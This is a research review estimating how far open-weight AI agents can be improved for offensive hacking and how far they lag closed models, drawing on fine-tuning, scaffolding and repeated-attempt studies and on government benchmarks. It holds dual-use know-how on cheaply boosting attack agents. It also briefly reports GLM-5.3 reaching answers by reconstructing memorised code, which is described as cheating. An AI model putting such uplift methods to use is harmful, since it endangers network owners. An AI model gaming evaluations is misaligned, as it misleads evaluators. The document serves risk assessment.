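The other reading is that scaffolds matter most on long attacks, where an agent has to remember what it found on one machine and use it on another. ARTEMIS supports this, since it gained almost nothing on Cybench and clearly more on the university network. Deng and colleagues' ablation on a network of five machines also supports it. With the better tools, which helped most on the web tasks, the agent still took over only two machines. Adding the planner raised the total to three, and adding the memory raised it to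 four. The numbers are small, and the baseline was again the bare loop, which did far worse than Codex on the web tasks.

For short tasks, an ordinary coding agent with a capable model seems to provide most of what a specialised scaffold offers. A specialised scaffold more plausibly makes a difference in long attacks, but this has been poorly tested. None of these studies gave a plain coding agent the same model, time and money as a specialised scaffold on a network of many machines, and none measured how much the scaffold's architecture itself adds for a large, recent open-weight model.

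## How much can an attacker improve an open-weight agent?

An attacker who has downloaded a model can try to improve the agent by training the model further, rewriting the scaffold or paying for more attempts. Two studies from 2025 estimated how much this helps, and they seem to disagree. Wei and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, raised an open-weight agent's score on hacking puzzles by more than 40 percent with less than $36 of computing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but the hacking scores of the company's own open-weight model barely changed.

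### What $36 bought

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in a scaffold from New York University. They assumed an attacker with eight hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and no help from experts, stronger models or published solutions.

An attacker can improve the agent in five ways. The attacker can restart a task from scratch repeatedly, which is called repeated sampling, or give the agent more rounds within one attempt. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its latest failure and writes advice for its next attempt. The other two methods are applied before the attack and require a separate set of practice tasks. In self-training, the attacker trains the model further on its own successful practice runs. In workflow refinement, the model repeatedly rewrites the scaffold's loop, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on the practice tasks.

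Most of the tests used InterCode, the set of high-school puzzles. Wei and colleagues dropped ten broken tasks, kept 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. Before it was improved, the agent solved 58 percent of these in a single attempt. The 40 percent gain is relative to that score, so the improved agent solved more than 81 percent (0.58 × 1.4 = 0.81).

The paper's counts of failed tasks show where the gain came from. The ranges in the first row cover two batches of runs, and the ranges in the third and fourth rows cover two versions of the agent.

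| Change to the agent | Attempts per task | Average tasks unsolved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.1 to 16.2 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Self-training | 1 | 16.6 to 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement | 1 | 13.2 to 13.4 |
| Repeated sampling | 10 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 |

Almost all of the improvement came from having more attempts. Ten plain attempts were enough to solve 29 of the 36 tasks, and prompt refinement, in which the model gives itself advice, added only a third of a task. Wei and colleagues call prompt refinement the most dangerous of the five levers because it searches more efficiently, but its advantage over plain repetition was small in these results. Prompt refinement needs only one extra answer from the model per attempt. Eight GPU-hours allowed about 33 plain attempts at each task, or 15 with prompt refinement.

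Wei and colleagues report that a model retrained on only 33 of its own successful runs beat the original on the test tasks. The failure counts don't show this improvement, but chance could hide a small gain, since the two batches of the unchanged agent differ by about one task. Training for longer made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. The average number of tasks it lost by issuing the same command until time ran out doubled from 0.9 to 1.8.

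Workflow refinement helped most when an agent had a single attempt, allowing it to solve about three more tasks. The original agent failed 2.9 tasks on average because the scaffold couldn't parse its output, while the redesigned agents failed none for that reason.

The agent did far worse on harder puzzles. In a single attempt it solved about 7 of NYU's 200 university-level tasks and 3 of the 40 in Cybench, and raising the limit from 20 rounds to 30 made almost no difference. Repeated attempts helped on both sets, but from a very low starting point.

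### How to count repeated attempts

Researchers report such results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Running k attempts once gives a noisy answer, so Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times and calculated pass@k from all the runs. With n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures.

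Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. There are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to pick four of those runs, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75.

Taking the success rate as 3/12 and calculating 1 − 0.75⁴ gives only 0.68. This method's answers are too low on average, because 3/12 is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel out when the failure rate is raised to the fourth power.

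The benchmark's score averages pass@k over all tasks, so it doesn't show how much the tasks differ. The agent needed about ten attempts to solve 81 percent of the InterCode tasks. If it had a 58 percent chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved 82 percent in two attempts (1 − 0.42²). It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and more attempts help little with either kind.

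The formula also assumes that the attempts don't influence one another, but in prompt refinement each attempt uses advice based on earlier failures. For that method, Wei and colleagues instead counted a task as solved if any attempt so far had succeeded.

### Targets that can be reset

Repeated attempts require a resettable target, meaning one that can return to its starting state. A stateful target keeps the effects of what the agent has done. A company's live network is stateful, since a clumsy attack may get the attacker's address blocked.

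The type of attack doesn't determine whether a target is resettable or stateful. An attacker can guess passwords indefinitely on a service that ignores failed logins, but not on one that counts them. Wei and colleagues also treat a target as resettable if the attacker can find many identical copies, because failing against one doesn't affect the others. A criminal willing to rob any of a thousand similar companies may therefore have a resettable target, even though each company's network is stateful.

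On a stateful target the attacker gets one attempt, so the relevant score is pass@1. That rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement, the two methods that improved results most. Giving the agent more rounds still helps a little, but the benefit stopped at 40 rounds, and the agent can't undo a bad step. Self-training and workflow refinement remain available because they happen before the attack, but they use a lot of compute for what they add. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, including the final test, and each round of workflow refinement took about two. The best single-attempt result in the table is 63 percent, compared with 81 percent after ten attempts.

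Even 63 percent may be too optimistic for a real stateful target, which can lock an account or alert a defender partway through an attack. Wei and colleagues used resettable puzzles, which do neither, and imitated the stateful case by counting only one attempt.

An attacker can partly get around the limit by studying the target, building a copy and practising on it. Wei and colleagues suggest this as a way to get practice tasks for self-training. It works only as far as the copy matches the target, and a copy based on what is visible from outside will probably lack its internal machines and defences.

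### OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues ran their experiment before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, evaluators estimate what an attacker could do after a model's release by training the model to be as dangerous as they can make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

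The main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The agent practised on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from high-school, college and uncategorised competitions, with access to a command line and security tools.

The agent also had a web browser, with sites that published solutions blocked. Browsing was almost useless for hacking, though it had produced much of the improvement in the parallel experiment on biology. 74 percent of the time, the trained agent didn't try to browse, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time.

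On professional-level CTF tasks, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on the cyber ranges, even though four of the five were easy and the other was medium difficulty.

Wallace and colleagues then tried training gpt-oss on successful runs by an unreleased predecessor of o3, and having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. No method other than reinforcement learning added more than four percentage points.

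They also estimated how far repetition alone could take the model. The answer was 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional CTF tasks. To get it, they fitted a curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts have the same chance of success as ten independent ones. If a single attempt succeeded 10 percent of the time, the agent would need 13 independent attempts to reach a 75 percent chance of success. If it needed 367 attempts instead, α would be about 0.44.

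The figure of 367 attempts is a rough extrapolation, and Wallace and colleagues call their own method naive. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Wei and colleagues draw the same distinction between resettable and stateful targets.

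### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Wei and colleagues compare one attempt by the original agent with many attempts by the improved one, and repeated attempts were the most effective improvement in their study. OpenAI's CTF scores are pass@12, so the original gpt-oss already had 12 attempts at every task. If Wei and colleagues had started from ten attempts, their baseline would have been about 81 percent, and ten attempts with prompt refinement would have raised it by less than one point.

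The tasks differed too. Wei and colleagues measured their large gain on high-school puzzles, while OpenAI trained its model on the easier sets and judged it on professional ones. Wei's team made little progress on Cybench, which suggests that its methods would also have worked poorly on OpenAI's test. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a hard test leaves more room to improve.

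OpenAI's explanation is that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Its remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as poor use of time and faulty tool calls, so practice at hacking puzzles didn't address them. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder is an older model that failed several tasks only because it formatted its output badly, which is easier to correct. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, training should help less-trained models more.

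Wallace and colleagues list their basic scaffold as a limitation and note that more elaborate ones, with better memory and several agents, have improved scores elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also used a simple scaffold, so scaffolding can't explain the difference between the studies. Both studies may underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because neither combined a strong scaffold with a trained model.

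OpenAI may also have had too few practice challenges. It considered its training set fairly small and incomplete, with good coverage of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### Models trained for hacking

A larger training set made a clear difference in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Most CTF competitions shut down their targets when they end, so models can't practise on them afterwards. The team, from Monash University and Amazon, instead used contestants' published accounts of how they had solved 4,610 challenges. A language model used these accounts to generate simulated runs, including mistakes and corrections, and the researchers trained open-weight models to imitate 9,464 of these runs. They excluded accounts from the competitions used in their tests.

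The tests used 323 tasks from the same three CTF sets that Wei and colleagues used, with one attempt at each task. The table shows the share of tasks that Alibaba's Qwen3 models solved before and after training.

| Model | InterCode | NYU | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 64.8% | 1.6 → 6.3% | 5.0 → 10.0% | 13.3 → 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 73.6% | 2.6 → 9.9% | 12.5 → 20.0% | 20.1 → 29.1% |
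| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 82.4% | 4.7 → 13.5% | 5.0 → 17.5% | 22.0 → 33.4% |

The largest model solved 37 more tasks than before. It came within four points of the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 37.2 percent in the same scaffold, and it cost much less per task. The gain in solved tasks appears on the first attempt, so unlike the gain from repetition, it would be available against a stateful target.

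Giving an untrained model more attempts doesn't easily replace training. On the NYU tasks, the untrained 14B model solved 2.0 percent with one attempt and 3.0 percent with two, while the trained version solved 7.7 and 9.6 percent. The trained model stayed ahead through five attempts, the most measured.

The amount of practice material greatly affected the results. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14B model on only a tenth of the challenges, about 460, it did slightly worse on InterCode than the untrained model. OpenAI used even fewer challenges, 264. The comparison is loose, since reinforcement learning can reuse a challenge many times in a way that imitation can't, but it supports the idea that OpenAI's practice set was small.

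Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the scaffold. The simulated runs followed the same scaffold format as the tests. One 7-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had trained for software engineering, solved nothing at first because it didn't follow the scaffold's instructions. After training on the simulated runs, it solved 46 percent of the InterCode tasks. Such gains may not carry over to a different scaffold. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites research on 16 general agent environments, in which agents trained on recorded runs did sharply worse after minimal changes to the interface.

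Other projects have trained small models. In 2024, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia introduced Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter model for network security that runs on local hardware. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) reports that, in simulation, Hackphyr performed comparably to much larger commercial models. A simulator leaves out many of the difficulties a real agent faces, such as a tool that pauses for input or rejects an option.

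*Pentest-R1* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in two stages. It solved 24.2 percent of AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks, compared with 21.2 percent for GPT-4o. AutoPenBench has only 33 tasks, so the difference is one task. The model also solved six of the 40 tasks in Cybench, or 15 percent, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is notable that a model that could run on a good home computer matched a closed model, but these scores don't show how much the training contributed.

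*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* lists several more security-trained models. xOffense, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, scored 72.7 percent on AutoPenBench, three times Pentest-R1's score. But it is also four times as large and works in a team of agents, so we can't tell from the scores which training was better. PrivEx-LLM succeeded in 95.8 percent of its attempts to gain administrator rights, at a hundredth of the cost of the alternative. Gaining those rights is one narrow stage of an attack, though, and according to the survey, specialised systems' gains are mostly limited to the kind of task they were designed for.

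CTF scores may also overstate what any of these models can do, because an agent can recall flags from its training data. The survey describes a study that ran the same agent on old and live competitions and found 71 such cases. Excluding them lowered the average success rate by 29 percent.

Researchers disagree about the best way to train an agent. The survey argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation because an agent rewarded for results can find attacks that no human has demonstrated. But successful attacks are rare at first, so the agent learns slowly, and resetting the target after every failure is expensive. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) found that reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation, which barely improved the original model. However, it graded only written attack plans, which might not work when carried out. In tests with actual attacks, imitation helped a great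 deal in Cyber-Zero but did almost nothing for gpt-oss.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., February 2026) still described trained offensive agents as underexplored. It points out that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, partly because publishing them raises ethical problems. Agents also have little experience with specialist security tools, and new attacks often don't resemble anything in the training data.

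### What further training did for GLM-5.3

Six months later, Z.ai announced a much larger improvement. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its main training on huge amounts of text. The card gives these scores:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
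|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Turn flaws into working attacks | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |

GLM-5.3 was modestly better than GLM-5.2 at triggering flaws and far better at exploiting them. Z.ai ran these tests itself. The card describes the test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so a change in settings may explain part of the difference, though it is unlikely to explain a threefold increase.

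GLM-5.2 was already a capable coding agent, and GLM-5.3 still improved on it, so earlier training doesn't set a fixed limit on later gains. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments, which KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes as longer and more realistic software-engineering tasks. Long tasks give a model practice in managing time, using tools and recovering from mistakes. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that weaknesses in these skills held back gpt-oss. According to the card, hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" as this training grew.

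Cyber-Zero offers some evidence against this explanation. In its tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering solved 12.7 percent of the hacking tasks, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2 percent. The researchers concluded that programming skill doesn't transfer to hacking. Both findings could be right if narrow training limits a model to one kind of task and one interface, while broader training on a much larger scale does not. Nobody outside Z.ai can check, because the company has not shown how much of the training involved security.

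The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 doesn't show what an attacker could do alone. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the models that Wei and colleagues and the Cyber-Zero team trained, and Z.ai has the staff, data and computing power of a leading developer. A criminal group with $36, or even $1 million, probably could not have made the same improvement.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to delay releasing its new model's weights by two weeks for safety work. The weights are now on Hugging Face, which counted about 410,000 downloads in one month.

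## How far behind closed frontier agents are open-weight agents?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Evaluators measure this lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the closed model that did about equally well, and counting the months between the two releases.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score far below the best of them. Evaluators from two governments placed GLM-5.2 about four months behind, but it scored less than half as much as the leading closed model on a test of exploit writing. The lag is the age of the closed model that the open-weight model matches, and it doesn't measure how much better newer closed models are.

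### AISI's comparison by release date

On the 70 narrow tasks in AISI's July 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the most capable models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The match held at all four levels of difficulty. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran similar tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

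AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with a higher limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this network, compared with five months on the narrow tasks.

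AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and a single awkward step in a network can stop a model completely, whereas failing one of 70 puzzles lowers its score by less than two points. Still, AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other ranges, and we would expect a larger lag on long attacks if small error rates compound.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. It used a different method that combines results from four benchmarks. CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and fits both to the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves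 a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it 91 percent of the time.

The scores on the two newest benchmarks show how much the frontier had moved since February. The margins are one standard error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

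The full ExploitBench tests agents on 41 software flaws. For each flaw, an agent can reach up to 16 milestones, from running the faulty code to making the program execute any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of milestones reached. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. All the models worked in simple loops, with about a million tokens per task on CTF-Archive.

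Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview reached more than two and a half times as many ExploitBench milestones as GLM-5.2. It led GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but did slightly worse on CTF-Archive. A single ability score per model can't show that a model is especially good at exploits, so "similar to Opus 4.6" describes an average over several kinds of work.

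### Measuring the distance in hours

A 2026 study by Lyptus Research converts models' scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, the tasks came from seven benchmarks, including InterCode, Cybench and CyberGym, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The best models had a horizon of 3.2 hours.

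The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed frontier models by 5.7 months, citing GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, as an example. Across 291 tasks, the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but the doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months.

If the frontier grows at a steady rate, a lag converts into a ratio:

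open-weight horizon ÷ closed horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If open-weight models lag closed models by 5.7 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, then the best open-weight model can complete tasks half as long as the best closed model can. It would manage tasks of about 1.6 hours when the closed model managed 3.2. At the older pace of one doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would have left the open-weight model at two-thirds of the closed model's task length. So if the lag stays the same while closed models improve faster, the gap in capability widens.

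The horizon also depends heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate, which is more than the open-weight lag. Giving one model five times the budget of another could therefore make the lag disappear or more than double it. The Lyptus researchers take the budget effect as a sign that they are still underestimating how fast models improve.

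### Kimi K3 against the newer closed models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. The company later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together within a week of its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models but doesn't express the difference in months.

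| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 percent figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage, and GLM-5.2's score of zero comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of a few points between reports means little.

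The second row of the table, arbitrary code execution, matters most to an attacker because it lets them take control of the target. The earlier milestones are only steps towards it, but ExploitBench gives credit for them, so Kimi K3 could score 32 percent without completing an exploit in any of the 41 tasks. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. Even that rate would be far below the leading closed models' average of 49 percent.

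Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones range in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, so Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45 percent. The difference in the average step reached still suggests that the gap is real.

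*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out two limits of this comparison. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't describe the models that customers can use. Kimi K3's place on CAISI's overall scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the other models' places.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn results

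Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3 and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent. That is within three points of the score CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model four months older. Z.ai tested its own model, while CAISI is an outside evaluator, but other evaluators found something similar. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's results, and Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits on its own. They also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

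A third government body, Japan's AI Safety Institute, reached a compatible result. In its evaluation, published on 30 October, GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores for the two models show about the same improvement.

On these results, open-weight models appear to be four months behind on exploit writing, even though July's leading models already scored some 20 points higher than GLM-5.3. Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index in October and matched the level closed frontier models had reached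 six to seven months earlier.

Irregular based its 13 long scenarios on real incidents, and GLM-5.2 had completed none of them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular first saw this progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That lag is longer than in the tests with shorter attacks, but it is a rough estimate because it compares when closed and open-weight models reached this stage, without matching their scores. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

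### Why the estimates differ

A good part of the spread in lag estimates comes from differences in the tasks tested. AISI and Irregular both found open-weight models closest to the frontier on short technical problems and further behind on attacks with many dependent steps. A composite index can therefore give a longer or shorter lag depending on how it weights the two kinds of task.

The size of the lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. AISI measures the time between the two models' releases. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which means March or April, counting back from October. GLM-5.3 was already two months old in October, so counting from its announcement would give a lag of about four to five months, close to AISI's figure for narrow tasks. A lag counted from today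 grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly.

Evaluators also have to decide which closed models to count. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which Fasano and colleagues say was meant to give them a head start. The model belongs in a comparison with every existing model, but not in one limited to models an ordinary customer can rent. Even the broader comparison may miss the best models, since laboratories test models internally before releasing them. Tech Jack Solutions says the true lag may be longer than the one Epoch's general index measures because the baseline omits these unpublished models.

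The gap to the best open-weight model can also shrink for users who lose access to a closed model, even if no open-weight model improves. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a US export order of June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

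Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI saw a similar difference in programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote. Private tests may also understate the abilities of open-weight models, because the people who run them often rent the models from outside hosts, and a poorly configured host can lower a model's score.

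Memorised material can distort the results of public tests. The company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which gave it an early clue or confirmed what it had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily give open-weight models an advantage. But a newer open-weight model may have been trained on more recent code than the older closed model it is supposed to match, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

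The evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models lag further in hacking or in general ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months, compared with four for hacking. Epoch found a longer lag for hacking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured the general lag in May, and Epoch's figure for hacking in October was two or three months longer. The general lag has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of three months from October 2025, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

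General scores are a poor guide to hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, only three points behind the closed Claude Opus 5. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent by Z.ai's count, while Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in the government test.

### How a short lag can hide a large gap

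The lag measures how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models have already passed, so it can't reflect a recent jump by closed models. AISI describes the progress that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 as among the largest jumps it has seen, and warns that its four-to-seven-month result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.2's closest match among closed models was from February, so its lag would have been four months even without Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

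Closed frontier models improved quickly during this period. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company. By July, four public closed models had completed The Last Ones. At that pace, a model only a few months behind the frontier can fail every attempt at an attack that the newest models usually complete.

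Because errors compound, a small difference in per-step reliability is enough to produce such a result. Without retries, an agent must succeed at 98.9 percent of steps to finish the 32-step range in seven runs out of ten, and at 93.1 percent to finish it in one out of ten. The two agents would score less than six points apart on a test of single steps, but the stronger one would complete the attack seven times as often.

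The lag is also a poor measure of how long defenders have to prepare. AISI values it as an estimate of that time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of releasing or withholding weights, separates three things that this use conflates: the lag between releases, the time a particular actor needs to find an adequate substitute through any channel, and the time until someone carries out an attack or puts a defence in place. An attacker who can misuse a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one, while another may have the weights on the day of release but need months to build anything useful with them.

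A model can also be well behind the frontier and still be good enough for a particular attack. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 was weaker than the best closed model at the time, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) found that it could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

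### Missing skill or weak persistence?

AISI does not determine which of these made GLM-5.2 stall on the range. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so it wasn't generally slow or failing from the start.

Results on the narrow tasks support persistence as the explanation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on them at every level of difficulty, but on the range it only matched the older Opus 4.5. If two models are equally good at short tasks and one gets further through a long attack, the difference probably lies in planning, memory or recovery from mistakes. But a score over 70 tasks averages many skills, and the twelfth step of the range may depend on one that GLM-5.2 lacks.

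Irregular found the same contrast in GLM-5.2, which did best on bounded technical tasks and completed none of the long scenarios. It showed strong ability in reverse engineering, cryptography and custom exploits. The bounded tasks it did best on included three that required several stages of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of approach after the first one failed.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run, but its other nine runs stopped around step 15 on average. Unreliability seems to explain most of this shortfall better than a missing skill does, since the agent got through every step once. A lucky guess might, however, have carried it past a step that it can't normally manage.

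On ExploitBench, by contrast, the open-weight models of July probably lacked some of the skill they needed. Each task involves a single program, so the agent has no network to map and no passwords to remember. Kimi K3 still completed none of the 41 exploits, while the leading closed models completed about half. Runs of up to 300 messages also require some persistence, which may explain part of the gap.

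GLM-5.3's results don't settle the matter because it improved at both persistence and exploitation. In the scenarios it completed, it coordinated work on several machines, built alternative routes through the network and repaired its own scripts, which suggests better persistence. Its ExploitBench score also more than doubled. Z.ai's training on long software tasks could have improved both abilities.

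An evaluator could separate the two explanations by restarting an agent at the step where it stalled, with an empty context and a short, accurate summary of what it had found. If the agent gets past the step, it had the skill but had lost track of its work. If it fails repeatedly, it probably lacks the skill. Records of individual runs would also help, because different patterns of failure can produce the same average. If ten runs all stop at step 11, that suggests one obstacle the model can't get past. If they stop anywhere between step 4 and step 18, that suggests unreliability.

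## Can scaffolding and cheap repeated attempts close the distance?

A better scaffold raises an open-weight model's score, but it narrows the gap with closed models only if it raises their scores less. Low prices might also help, since an attacker can sometimes make dozens of attempts with an open-weight model for the cost of one with a closed model. Repeated attempts help only if the model occasionally succeeds and the attacker can try again after failing.

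### Two gaps

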